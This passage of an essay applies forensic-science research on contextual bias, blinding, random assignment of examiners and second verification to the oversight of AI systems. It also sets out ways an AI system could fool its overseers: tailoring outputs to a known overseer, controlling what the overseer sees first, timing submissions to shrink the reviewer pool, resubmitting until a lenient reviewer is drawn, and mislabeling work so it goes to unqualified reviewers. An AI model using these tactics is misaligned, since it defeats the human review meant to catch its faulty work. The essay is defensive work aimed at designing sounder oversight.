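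*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. It is much less clear how often context changes the outcome of real cases. In March 2025, OSAC, the American body that coordinates forensic standards, still listed the effects of contextual information on fingerprint work as a research need (OSAC, 2025).

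### Checking a computer's suggestions

The forensic task closest to AI oversight is reviewing the output of an automated fingerprint system, which searches a database for prints that resemble a latent print and returns a ranked list of candidates. An examiner then decides whether any of them match. In one experiment, 23 examiners received 3,680 such lists, with an average of 15 candidates each, as part of their normal casework. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had moved to a position at or near the top or bottom.

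The position of the true match affected how often examiners wrongly dismissed it or called it inconclusive. Their false matches tended to come from the top of the list, sometimes even when the true match was further down. Stewart and Kukucka add that examiners spent longer on whichever print came first. The similarity scores attached to the true matches made no difference.

The examiners' habit was sensible, because in ordinary searches the true match is usually the first candidate. It failed only when someone else controlled the order. Overseers of an AI system that is usually right will develop similar habits, and the system can exploit those habits if it also decides what the overseers see first. Most overseers would share this habit, so a system could exploit it without knowing who was judging.

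Stewart and Kukucka tested a similar situation with faces. They recruited 149 American adults, who compared a surveillance image of a criminal with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. All the candidates were presumably innocent. The researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84 in one task and a biographical detail in the other.

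| Information beside the face | Similarity rating (out of 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| Already in prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces looked, but not whom they picked. The criminal record had a larger effect on the choice. About half of those who picked anyone chose the man with similar convictions, compared with the third expected by chance.

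The apparent effect of the scores may be an effect of order, because the first face always had a score of 98 and the last always had 84. That would agree with the fingerprint study, which found an effect of position but not of scores. The two tasks also used faces of different races, so they can't show whether stories sway people more than numbers do. The participants were untrained, and only 14 per cent made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check. Stewart and Kukucka think inattention probably made the effects look smaller than they are.

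The proposed remedy is to hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that Dutch police examiners see a candidate's print, file number and score, but not the name, and only after they have finished analysing the latent print. The force is considering hiding the score and shuffling the list as well, though the paper says this needs more research.

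### Releasing information in stages

Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded (LSU-E) is a procedure for deciding what an expert sees and when. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* that under LSU-E, experts should receive only information relevant to their task and should always start with the evidence itself. They should then receive the remaining information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

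Thompson gives a precise test of relevance, which he takes from a US national commission on forensic science. Let $E$ be what the examiner observes in the two prints, $H$ the hypothesis that they come from the same finger, $A$ the hypothesis that they come from different fingers, and $C$ some further fact about the case. The fact is relevant to the task if

$P(E \mid H, C) \neq P(E \mid H)$ or $P(E \mid A, C) \neq P(E \mid A)$

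A relevant fact changes how similar two prints should look if they came from the same finger, or if they didn't. For example, a curved surface can distort a print, so two prints from the same finger may look less alike. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but it doesn't change how similar the prints should look if the suspect left it or if someone else did.

A hypothetical burglary illustrates the procedure. The police find a latent print on a bottle. Their suspect has an earlier conviction for burglary and has confessed.

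1. A case manager, who will not compare the prints himself, reads the whole file. He sends the examiner a photograph of the latent print and tells her that it came from a curved bottle. He holds back the confession, the conviction and the suspect's name.
2. The examiner studies the latent print alone. She marks its features, notes which are clear and which are doubtful, decides whether there is enough detail for a comparison, and records all this.
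3. The case manager releases the suspect's reference print. If it draws her attention to something she missed in the latent print, she may revise her notes, but she records that she did so after seeing the reference print. A stricter version of the rule lets her revise only the doubtful features.
4. She records her conclusion. A second examiner may then repeat the comparison without knowing what she decided.
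5. The police, and later the court, weigh her conclusion together with the confession.

The second and third steps guard against working backwards, which means finding features in a blurred print because they are visible in the clean one. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013), in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more inclined to treat a latent print as suitable for comparison when a non-matching reference print lay beside it, and less inclined when the reference print matched. The measure was rough, because when a reference print was present, the researchers inferred suitability from the examiner's verdict and counted "inconclusive" as a sign of doubt about the latent print.

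The FBI now requires examiners to document the latent print before they look at any known print. NIST's *Latent Print Examination and Human Factors* (2012), a report by a US expert group, recommends that laboratories treat later changes with caution and record when they happened (quoted in Fraser-Mackenzie et al.).

The case manager protects the examiner from bias but takes on much of that risk himself. He knows everything about the case, and he can give it away through a remark or his choice of what to send. Krane, Ford and colleagues, in *Sequential Unmasking*, therefore propose an information firewall between case managers and analysts. Without such controls, much of this information reaches examiners. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40 per cent of the time. He also argues that neither experience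 nor a determination to be fair protects examiners from bias.

Even specialists disagree about the right order in which to examine evidence. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse from a recording of the child's interview, its transcript and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript first, then watch the recording, then read the statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some thought the recording was the most accurate evidence, and others feared that the child's visible emotion would sway them.

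The experiments on context are a good reason to use LSU-E, but they don't measure how many errors it prevents. To measure that, a laboratory would have to compare error rates with and without the procedure on cases with known answers.

### When context makes experts more accurate

Withholding true information from an expert can seem counterproductive. If most suspects who confess are guilty, an examiner who hears about a confession should make the right call more often. Thompson quotes a paper by Curley and others which argues that such information "may even promote accurate decision-making". A later experiment by Curley and colleagues gives this some support. They showed 195 people short videos resembling security footage, then showed them a face and asked whether it belonged to the person in the video. When it did, being told that the face matched made participants more accurate, more confident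 and faster. Skill at recognising faces did not protect them from the influence of such statements.

Thompson replies that an examiner can become more accurate while her evidence becomes less useful. He fits a model to the results of an earlier accuracy test of fingerprint examiners. In the model, the similarity between two prints from different fingers follows a bell curve. The similarity between two prints from the same finger follows a second curve, which has a higher average but overlaps the first. The examiner declares a match when the similarity exceeds her threshold. In the test, that threshold was 2.97 standard deviations above the average for different fingers, and examiners declared a match about 500 times as often for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers.

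If a confession leads the examiner to lower her threshold to 2.75, this ratio falls to about 250. At a threshold of 2, it is below 40. She catches more true matches, but false matches grow by a much larger factor because there were almost none before. A jury can't see that the threshold has moved. It may also count the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint evidence that the confession influenced.

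Thompson then models a simple legal system that includes the examiner. An eyewitness picks out 80 per cent of guilty suspects and 30 per cent of innocent ones. The court convicts when the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect. When the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the fingerprints are inconclusive, it convicts half the time. Each correct verdict scores 1, each false acquittal −1 and each false conviction −10. The last three columns give the score per 100 suspects.

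| Threshold | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Score if 10% are guilty | Score if 50% are guilty | Score if 90% are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.0 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.5 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 2.0 | 74.4% | 6.30% | 33 | 40 | 47 |

The objection is therefore partly right. When nine suspects in ten are guilty, the lower thresholds give better results overall, even though an innocent suspect faces about ten times as much risk at the lowest threshold in the table as at the highest. Thompson accepts this but doubts that examiners can judge the strength of the other evidence, and he argues that weighing it is not their job. He uses the model's numbers to illustrate a principle, not to estimate real conviction rates.

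Only the last column resembles AI oversight, because a good system's work is usually right. Suppose nine in ten of its programs are sound. An overseer who doesn't know this record is 20 times as likely to approve a sound program as a faulty one, so the odds that an approved program is sound rise from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1. If she learns the record and relaxes, that ratio might fall to 5, and the odds to 45 to 1. A manager who knows the record but doesn't realise that the overseer has already relied on it would expect one in every 181 approved programs to be faulty, when the true figure would be one in 46.

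Tailoring does something that Thompson's model leaves out. The model holds the evidence fixed and moves the threshold, whereas a tailoring system makes wrong work look better while the threshold stays put. If $t$ is the overseer's threshold, $s$ is the amount by which tailoring improves the look of wrong outputs, and $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point, then

share of wrong outputs approved = $1 - \Phi(t - s)$

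With Thompson's threshold of 2.97, the share of wrong outputs approved is 0.15 per cent without tailoring and 0.68 per cent when $s$ is half a standard deviation. Lowering the threshold by half a standard deviation would have the same effect on wrong outputs, but it would also raise the overseer's approval of right outputs from about 64 to 75 per cent, which a manager might notice. Tailoring only the wrong outputs leaves that figure unchanged. Keeping irrelevant facts from the overseer can hold her threshold steady, but it can't stop a system from making its mistakes look better.

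### Hiding information from the overseer

The test of relevance applies to AI oversight with little change. A fact is relevant if it changes what the overseer should expect to see in sound work or in faulty work. If a program has to run on very old hardware, clumsy code may be a sign of care, so the overseer needs to know about the hardware. The system's good record is not relevant in this sense, because it only makes sound work more likely in general. A code review modelled on LSU-E might release information as follows.

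| Information | When the overseer sees it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its constraints | At the start | She can't judge the work without them |
| The program | At the start | It is the evidence itself |
| Test results, with a list of what the tests cover | After her first notes | They are real evidence but draw attention away from what they don't cover |
| The system's explanation | After a provisional verdict | It may reveal something she missed or steer her past a fault |
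| The system's name, record and stated confidence | After her final verdict | They bear on how often such work is sound, which a manager can weigh separately |

If the system offers several solutions, the overseer should see them in random order and without the system's ranking. The organisation has to enforce this blinding through the software she uses, because a system that controls its own presentation can put its explanation into the program's comments. Removing the comments would help, but a reader needs some of them.

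Sometimes an overseer can't reach a useful verdict without the system's explanation. For example, she may be unable to follow a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics until she reads what each step is for. Before reading the explanation, she could still write down what a correct proof would have to establish and which steps she expects to be hard. She could then check whether the explanation addresses them.

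Later information can still sway an overseer who has already recorded her verdict. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Rahman and colleagues, people recorded their own view before they saw the AI system's answer, and its wrong answers still swayed many of them. Stewart and Kukucka likewise argue that when a computer's scores are revealed after a decision is recorded, the record makes their influence visible but doesn't necessarily prevent it. An organisation could use the record to re-examine approvals that followed a sharp change of mind.

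This kind of blinding weakens the fourth premise, that using an overseer's biases works. It gives a system fewer ways to influence her, which helps especially when she is swayed by confident explanations or impressive lists of tests. It doesn't help the reviewer who never checks how programs handle dates, because the date error is in the program itself.

### Hiding the overseer from the system

Hiding the overseer's identity from the system is meant to make the second premise false, so that the system can't learn her individual biases. If it works, it also removes the cue that training would need to reward different behaviour for different people. In the equation for a reward model's best prediction, the weight on each overseer's ratings would then equal her share of the pool, regardless of the prompt. The model would still learn the biases that most overseers share.

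The most basic step is to remove names, account details, stored profiles and memories of earlier conversations from everything the system sees, but that is unlikely to be enough. When Williams and colleagues stopped describing their exploitable users as gullible, the trained model still distinguished them from other users, presumably by other cues. Staab and colleagues found that ordinary anonymisation of text did little to stop the models they tested from inferring personal attributes.

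Removing an overseer's name from her comments is therefore not enough. She could choose from a fixed list of faults, or an intermediary could rewrite her comments in a standard style. The intermediary would know who the overseer is but pass on only what the system needs to correct its work. If the intermediary is itself an AI system, the other system must not have access to its logs or be trained on them. Standard comments also give the system less to learn from. "Fails on some dates" reveals less about the overseer than a paragraph in her own style about leap years, but it is harder for the system to act on.

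Developers would also have to stop storing feedback by person, at least anywhere that the system or its training process can use it. They could pool ratings from many overseers, shuffle them and remove the identifying labels before training. But a developer who can't tell whose ratings are whose can't correct for a harsh rater or discard a careless one. One compromise is to make these corrections first, in a separate database, and send only the corrected, anonymous ratings to training.

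Even without a name or comment attached, verdicts can reveal who gave them if the system sees several from the same person. Of the two overseers in the earlier example, one approves 90 per cent of answers that include references and the other approves 50 per cent. Suppose a system starts with even odds on which of them is judging, then sees five such answers approved in a row. Each approval multiplies the odds in favour of the lenient overseer by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so after five the odds are about 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. To prevent this, the system must be unable to link one verdict to the next, for example because it starts each task with no memory of earlier verdicts.

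The two kinds of blinding also conflict. Staged release produces a detailed record of what each overseer noticed unaided, which explanation changed her mind and in which direction. An organisation needs that record to find out where its overseers go wrong, but a system with access to it could easily learn their weaknesses. The record should therefore be kept from the system by the same kind of firewall that Krane and colleagues wanted around the case manager.

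The experiments on context support hiding irrelevant information from overseers. No forensic experiment described here tests whether it helps to hide information about the judge, because the danger in a laboratory comes from what the examiner knows. The case for hiding information about overseers from AI systems rests on evidence that models can recognise people and adapt to them. Nobody has yet shown that hiding this information reduces the number of wrong outputs overseers approve.

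### What blinding cannot hide

An overseer has to see the output, so she will be exposed to any tailoring in it. A laboratory can separate a fingerprint from the detective's opinion of the suspect, but an AI system produces both the evidence and the argument for it, often in the same text.

Hiding the judge from the system is not always possible either. The user of a commercial assistant both writes the prompts and judges the answers, and the assistant has to read what she writes. She may also want it to remember that she is a beginner or that she prefers short answers. Deleting her profile would remove information the assistant could use to tailor answers to her biases, but it would also prevent this legitimate adaptation. Blinding suits organisations in which one person sets the task and another reviews the result.

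Anonymity can also weaken accountability. An overseer whose name appears on an approval has a reason to be careful, and someone harmed by a bad decision may need to know who made it. Forensic examiners, for example, sometimes have to defend their conclusions in court, according to NIST's report. An organisation can preserve much of this accountability by hiding the overseer's identity from the system while keeping it on file for managers and investigators. In scientific peer review, similarly, conference organisers know who wrote each review but the papers' authors do not. But the conference reviews that Desai and colleagues studied had this protection, and a model still identified the right reviewer for more than half of them.

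Finally, hiding a judge's name makes her anonymous only if other people could also be the judge. If only one engineer at a company reviews security code, hiding her name achieves nothing, because the subject of the work reveals who will judge it.

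## Random assignment of overseers

Random assignment means choosing at random who judges each case, so that nobody can predict or pick the judge. This can protect overseers even from a system that has complete information about their weaknesses, because the system can't predict which overseer to write for. An organisation can combine random assignment with blinding, which tries to stop a system from recognising its overseer.

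Assigning overseers at random can stop an interested party from choosing a lenient one, provided that party does not control the draw. It can also stop an AI system from tailoring its output to a particular overseer, but only if the output is final before the overseer is drawn.

### Fixing the output before the draw

Suppose a company has 30 engineers who can review code written by an AI system. When the system submits a program, the company's software stores a copy that the system can't change and only then draws a reviewer at random. The system may have information that one of the engineers never looks closely at how programs handle dates, but when it wrote the program, she had only one chance in 30 of reviewing it. If the software draws the reviewer first and the system can access the result, even a fair draw gives no protection against tailoring.

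This order is hard to keep in ordinary code review, because reviewers ask questions and request changes, and the system may recognise a reviewer from her comments and tailor the next version to her. The company could have a new, randomly chosen reviewer give the final verdict on the revised program, though this would require a second reading.

The draw also has to be unpredictable. A rota shares the work fairly but reveals who comes next. If the software draws only from people on duty, and only two of 30 overseers work at night, an AI that can choose when to submit its output can cut the pool to two by submitting then. Drawing from all 30 and waiting for the chosen person avoids this but is slow.

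In training, a late draw removes a clue that a reward model could otherwise learn from. If a lottery picks the rater after $x$, everything the model sees, is complete and takes no account of it, the weights in the earlier equation for the model's best prediction no longer depend on $x$:

$P(H = h \mid x) = P(H = h)$

for every $x$, however recognisable the raters are. The equality fails when people rate the answers to their own prompts, as users of commercial assistants do. A developer could pass those answers to somebody else for rating, but that person may not know what the user wanted.

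### How much a late draw can remove

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much protection to expect. Overseer $j$ gives output $i$ a score of

$s_{ij} = q + b_i + a_{ij}$

where $q$ is the output's true quality, $b_i$ is shared bias and $a_{ij}$ is that overseer's individual bias. The system has ten versions of equal quality, so any gain from choosing among them is undeserved. Both biases follow bell curves with an average of zero, and their standard deviations are 3 points for shared bias and 4 for individual bias. The system can predict every bias exactly and submits the version with the highest expected score.

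The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a known judge, the shared and individual biases together have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5 points, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 5, or 7.7 points. If the judge is drawn at random from a large pool after the system has submitted, the individual biases average out to zero and the system can exploit only the shared bias, so the expected gain is 1.54 × 3, or 4.6 points.

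| Who judges | Standard deviation of the bias the system can exploit | Expected undeserved gain |
|---|---|---|
| One known overseer | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| A known panel of four, with scores averaged | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| One overseer drawn later from a known pool of four | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| One overseer drawn later from a known pool of 20 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| One overseer drawn later from a large pool | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Drawing one overseer from a pool of four gives the same expected protection as having all four judge the work, for a quarter of the effort. (A panel has other advantages, such as averaging out occasion noise, though it helps less if its members' errors are correlated.)

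The draw removes less than the size of the individual biases might suggest. When the system knows the judge, individual bias contributes 4.9 of the 7.7 points and shared bias 2.8. The version that best exploits one bias seldom best exploits the other, so the system compromises between them. With a late draw, it can choose purely on shared bias, which raises its gain from shared bias from 2.8 to 4.6 points.

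A system that always tailored its outputs to one overseer would gain only 2.8 points on average when someone else judged them. It would gain more from outputs that weren't tailored to any individual, much as generic donation appeals sometimes did better than appeals written for the wrong type of reader. Training in which the overseer is drawn at random after the output is written would therefore favour outputs that exploit weaknesses most overseers share.

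In this model, a late draw from a large pool removes 40 per cent of the gain, however many versions the system can choose from. The percentage depends on the mix of shared and individual bias. In the fingerprint retest by Ulery and colleagues, shared bias added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a repeated error, and individual bias added a further 11. If shared and individual variance were in that proportion, a late draw would remove about 30 per cent of the gain (1 − √(10/21)). This estimate is rough, because rare errors don't follow a bell curve.

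It may also be too high, since part of the individual component in the retest was probably a general readiness to rule out a match. Like an overseer's overall leniency, such a tendency affects all ten versions equally, so it gives a system no reason to prefer one of them. Leniency does matter when somebody can choose the overseer or try again with another.

### Forensic experts and the side that hires them

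Forensic science offers much less evidence on random assignment than on blinding. No study seems to have compared the accuracy of examiners drawn by lot with that of examiners chosen by someone. LSU-E, the procedure for releasing information in stages, governs what an examiner sees and when, but not who the examiner is. A case manager who knew that one examiner rarely calls a comparison inconclusive could send her all the doubtful prints and still follow the procedure.

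The closest research concerns expert witnesses in American courts, where each side usually hires its own. Field studies have found that experts' opinions tend to favour the side that hired them. As *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out, such studies can't explain why. Lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way, or experts may come to favour whoever hired them. Random assignment would prevent lawyers from picking sympathetic experts, but it might do nothing to stop experts from coming to favour the side they are assigned to.

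*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment that ruled out selection by lawyers. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in return for later paid work, and 118 from 15 states accepted. Three weeks after the training, 108 of them returned to score the files of sex offenders whom a state was supposedly considering for long-term detention. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and told half of them, chosen at random, that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence. All the experts scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the job was a deception.

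On a standard psychopathy checklist, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored all three offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3 per cent of the time. Palo Alto University notes that the effect was weaker on a second, more structured test that relies less on the expert's judgement.

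The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen defence expert would still give a higher score than a randomly chosen prosecution expert about 27 per cent of the time. The hiring side therefore influenced experts' opinions but did not determine them, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* adds that not every expert showed the bias. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that being hired makes experts feel part of a team, and that they may then give more weight to evidence that suits their side.

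Random assignment does not remove bias that comes from whom overseers work for. Murrie and colleagues randomly assigned experts to a side in their experiment, and the experts still tended to favour the side they worked for. If an AI company randomly picks its overseers from the team that wants to release a product, they may all lean towards approval.

The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed blind expertise, in which a litigant asks a neutral intermediary for an expert opinion. The intermediary selects and pays a qualified expert, who reviews the case without knowing which side asked. According to the Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, the lawyer still specifies the expert's qualifications and supplies the file of facts. A lawyer could therefore influence the result by asking for an unusually narrow specialty or leaving facts out of the file.

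In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum tested with 275 mock jurors whether blinded experts are more persuasive, not whether they are more accurate. The case for greater accuracy rests mainly on theory and on experiments such as the one by Murrie and colleagues.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested random assignment in a two-year trial with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements, so auditors were presumably inventing some readings. A reputation for leniency also helped auditors win business. According to Duflo and colleagues'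 summary of the trial, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent.

For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning.
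- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The changes reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the changed conditions rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

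The trial introduced all four changes together, so its results can't isolate the effect of random assignment. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some independent checks. But a randomly assigned auditor also needs a fee that covers the work, and without checks a plant could bribe whichever auditor was assigned.

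The auditors in Gujarat misreported because it was profitable, whereas an overseer who falls for a tailored output may be trying hard to judge it correctly. The plants also arranged the audit dates in advance, so they had time to prepare. The trial is therefore evidence about preventing those under review from choosing their reviewers, not about whether randomly assigning reviewers at a late stage prevents tailoring. It is most relevant to companies where the team that built an AI system also decides who approves it. India has since adopted random selection of environmental auditors in national rules, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*.

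### Conferences that assign reviewers partly at random

Large computer science conferences come closer to the order that AI oversight needs, because authors submit their papers before the organisers assign reviewers. Software usually scores how well each reviewer matches each paper, based on the reviewer's publications and bids, which are requests to review particular papers. It then finds the assignment with the highest total score. Some reviewers have exploited this to be assigned a friend's paper and praise it, or a rival's paper and get it rejected.

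In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a reviewer manipulating his bids to get a chosen paper, using data from a 2018 conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. A reviewer whose publications made him the eighth-best match for a paper never received it without bidding, but always received it when he bid for it and against all the others.

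Their solution limits the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper. If $S_{rp}$ is the match score for reviewer $r$ and paper $p$, and $F_{rp}$ is the probability of assigning that reviewer to that paper, the software chooses the probabilities that maximise

$\sum_{r,p} S_{rp} F_{rp}$, with every $F_{rp} \leq c$

where $c$ is the cap. It also ensures that each paper gets the right number of reviewers and that no reviewer gets too many papers. A lottery then turns the probabilities into an actual assignment. The draws have to be linked to keep everyone's workload within its limit. For example, if two reviewers each have a 50 per cent chance of getting each of two papers, and each paper needs one reviewer, a single coin toss decides who gets which.

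With a cap of 50 per cent, the assignments kept 90.8 per cent of the highest possible total match score, and the simulated cheat never had more than a 50 per cent chance of success. Jecmen and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how much the method reduces manipulation at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are cheating.

Random assignment seems to sacrifice little expertise. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, studied a workshop with 35 reviewers and the AAAI 2022 conference, which had 3,145. The workshop capped the probability of assigning any given reviewer to a given paper at 50 per cent, and AAAI capped it at 52 per cent. Some papers therefore went to reviewers who were not the best match, which let the researchers estimate how the reviews would have differed without randomisation. Randomisation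 reduced review quality very little. However, the researchers measured quality by the reviewers' own ratings of their expertise and confidence, which don't show whether a reviewer missed a serious mistake.

Later conferences have used randomisation cautiously. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) report that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, kept 98 per cent of the highest possible match score when it randomised reviewer assignments in 2024. But the most likely reviewer for a paper still had, on average, an 86 per cent chance of getting it, and no reviewer had more than a 90 per cent chance of getting a particular paper.

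*Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also penalises suspicious combinations of people. In the first round of reviewing, with 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers, the method kept 97.2 per cent of the highest possible match score. It produced no cases in which two people who had bid for each other's papers got to review them, whereas the standard method would have produced 950. It also reduced the number of pairs of past co-authors reviewing the same paper from 1,028 to 158. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026), by the same researchers, tests the method with a cap of 90 per cent.

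A cap that high would do little against tailoring. In the illustrative model above, if one overseer has probability $c$ of judging the system's work and the remaining probability is spread over many others, the expected gain is 1.54 × √(9 + 16$c$²).

| Highest probability for any overseer | Expected undeserved gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7 |
| 90% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 |
| 10% | 4.7 |

A 90 per cent cap achieves about a sixth of the reduction that a draw from a large pool would, while a 50 per cent cap achieves about 70 per cent of it. An organisation can therefore favour the best-qualified overseer somewhat and still get most of the protection, but it has to send her only half of the work she is best placed to judge.

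Random assignment also makes overseers easier to compare. If one overseer approves 90 per cent of the work she reviews and her colleagues approve 70 per cent, she may be lenient, or somebody may be sending her better work. Under random assignment, the second explanation becomes unlikely once she has reviewed enough work.

### Trying again with another judge

A system that can resubmit rejected work can defeat a random draw. Suppose 2 per cent of overseers are so lenient that they would approve a certain faulty program. A single draw reaches one of them with probability 2 per cent. If every resubmission goes to a freshly drawn overseer from a large pool, the probability of reaching at least one lenient overseer in $n$ attempts is

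$1 - 0.98^n$

which is 33 per cent after 20 attempts and 87 per cent after 100. The system doesn't need to know who the lenient overseers are. Fresh draws are worse here than a permanently assigned strict overseer, who would keep rejecting the program apart from occasional lapses.

Litigants can do something similar by consulting several experts and presenting only the most favourable opinion, which the legal scholar Jonah Gelbach calls "expert mining". Blind expertise doesn't prevent this if a litigant can keep an unfavourable opinion private and ask for another. Robertson's essay *The problem of biased experts, and blinding as a solution* discusses two remedies that Gelbach considered. Courts could require litigants to disclose how many experts they consulted, or they could exclude every opinion after the first.

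An organisation that oversees AI systems could tell each new overseer how many colleagues have already rejected a piece of work. That would warn her but might also sway her judgement. Refusing all resubmissions would be too strict, since correcting faulty work is a main purpose of review. Sending every revision back to the original overseer would stop the system from searching for a lenient one, but would give it repeated chances to learn what she notices and tailor its next version to her.

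It may be better to require two approvals for revised work, one from the original overseer and one from a newly drawn colleague. The original overseer can check whether the system has dealt with her objections. If she is strict, the system can't get its work approved by having new overseers drawn until one is lenient. If the system tailors the work to her, it still has to satisfy a colleague it couldn't predict.

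Either approach requires the organisation to recognise a resubmission. A system could rename the variables in a rejected program or divide it into parts and submit them separately. Counting attempts at the same task would be more reliable than comparing the text of the programs.

### Expertise and small pools

Random assignment works best when many people can judge the work equally well. Suppose two of the company's 30 engineers are cryptographers, who miss 10 per cent of faults in encryption code, or 20 per cent when the system tailors the code to them. The other 28 engineers miss half of the faults. Drawing at random from all 30 would protect against tailoring but let through nearly half of the faults on average, far more than the cryptographers would miss even with tailoring. The company should therefore draw only from people who are competent to judge the work.

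Random assignment helps much less, though, when only two people are qualified. In the illustrative model, the expected gain is 6.3 points for a known pool of two, compared with 7.7 for one known overseer and 4.6 for a large pool. The number of qualified people also limits how low a cap can be. One conference in Jecmen and colleagues' tests had 24 reviewers and needed three reviews per paper. A 10 per cent cap was impossible because it would have given each paper at most 2.4 reviewers on average.

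A large pool can also offer as little protection as a small one if its members are very similar. Engineers who trained together and follow the same checklist may all overlook the same faults. Even if engineers elsewhere would catch those faults, choosing at random within the pool doesn't help. The AAAI method rewards assignments that give a paper reviewers from different regions, partly to reduce such shared errors. An AI company could draw overseers from several teams, or from outside the company if confidentiality allows.

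Matching work to experts can also be manipulated. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (Hsieh, Raghunathan and Shah, 2025) showed that authors and reviewers can collude to exploit software that matches papers to reviewers by their text, even without bidding. An AI system might do something similar without a human accomplice if it writes the description used to decide who is qualified to judge its work. For example, it could describe a change to the encryption code as a change to the user interface, and the overseer would then be drawn from people who know little about encryption. A person, or software outside the system's control, should classify the work before the draw.

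Scalable oversight could enlarge the pool of overseers by dividing a hard question into parts that more people can judge. A company with two cryptographers may have 20 engineers who can check whether a program ever writes an encryption key to a log file. The cryptographers would still have to judge the parts that nobody else understands, and on those parts a system would have only two possible readers to write for.

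## Independent verification by a second overseer

An organisation can have two people judge important work, so that an output tailored to one overseer's weaknesses also has to get past someone who may not share them. The benefit depends on how independent the second judgement is. Many forensic laboratories require a second examiner to verify a match, but the FBI's mistaken fingerprint identification of Brandon Mayfield shows that several experts can agree on a wrong match.

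### Four examiners and the wrong man

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, part of a 2006 review, reports that an examiner named Green marked seven features of the print and searched a database of prints from tens of millions of people. Green declared a match with one of the candidates from the search, an Oregon lawyer named Mayfield.

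John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match knowing that Green had already made it. The unit's head, Wieners, reviewed their results and agreed. He later said his high regard for both men had biased him. After the FBI arrested Mayfield in May, a court appointed an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected. Moses also thought the print was Mayfield's.

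Spanish police had reported on 13 April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI laboratory didn't find out why before repeating its conclusion. Two days later its staff told the FBI's counterterrorism division that they were "absolutely confident", and the following week Wieners went to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. About two weeks after Mayfield's arrest, the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification, and Mayfield left custody after 14 days.

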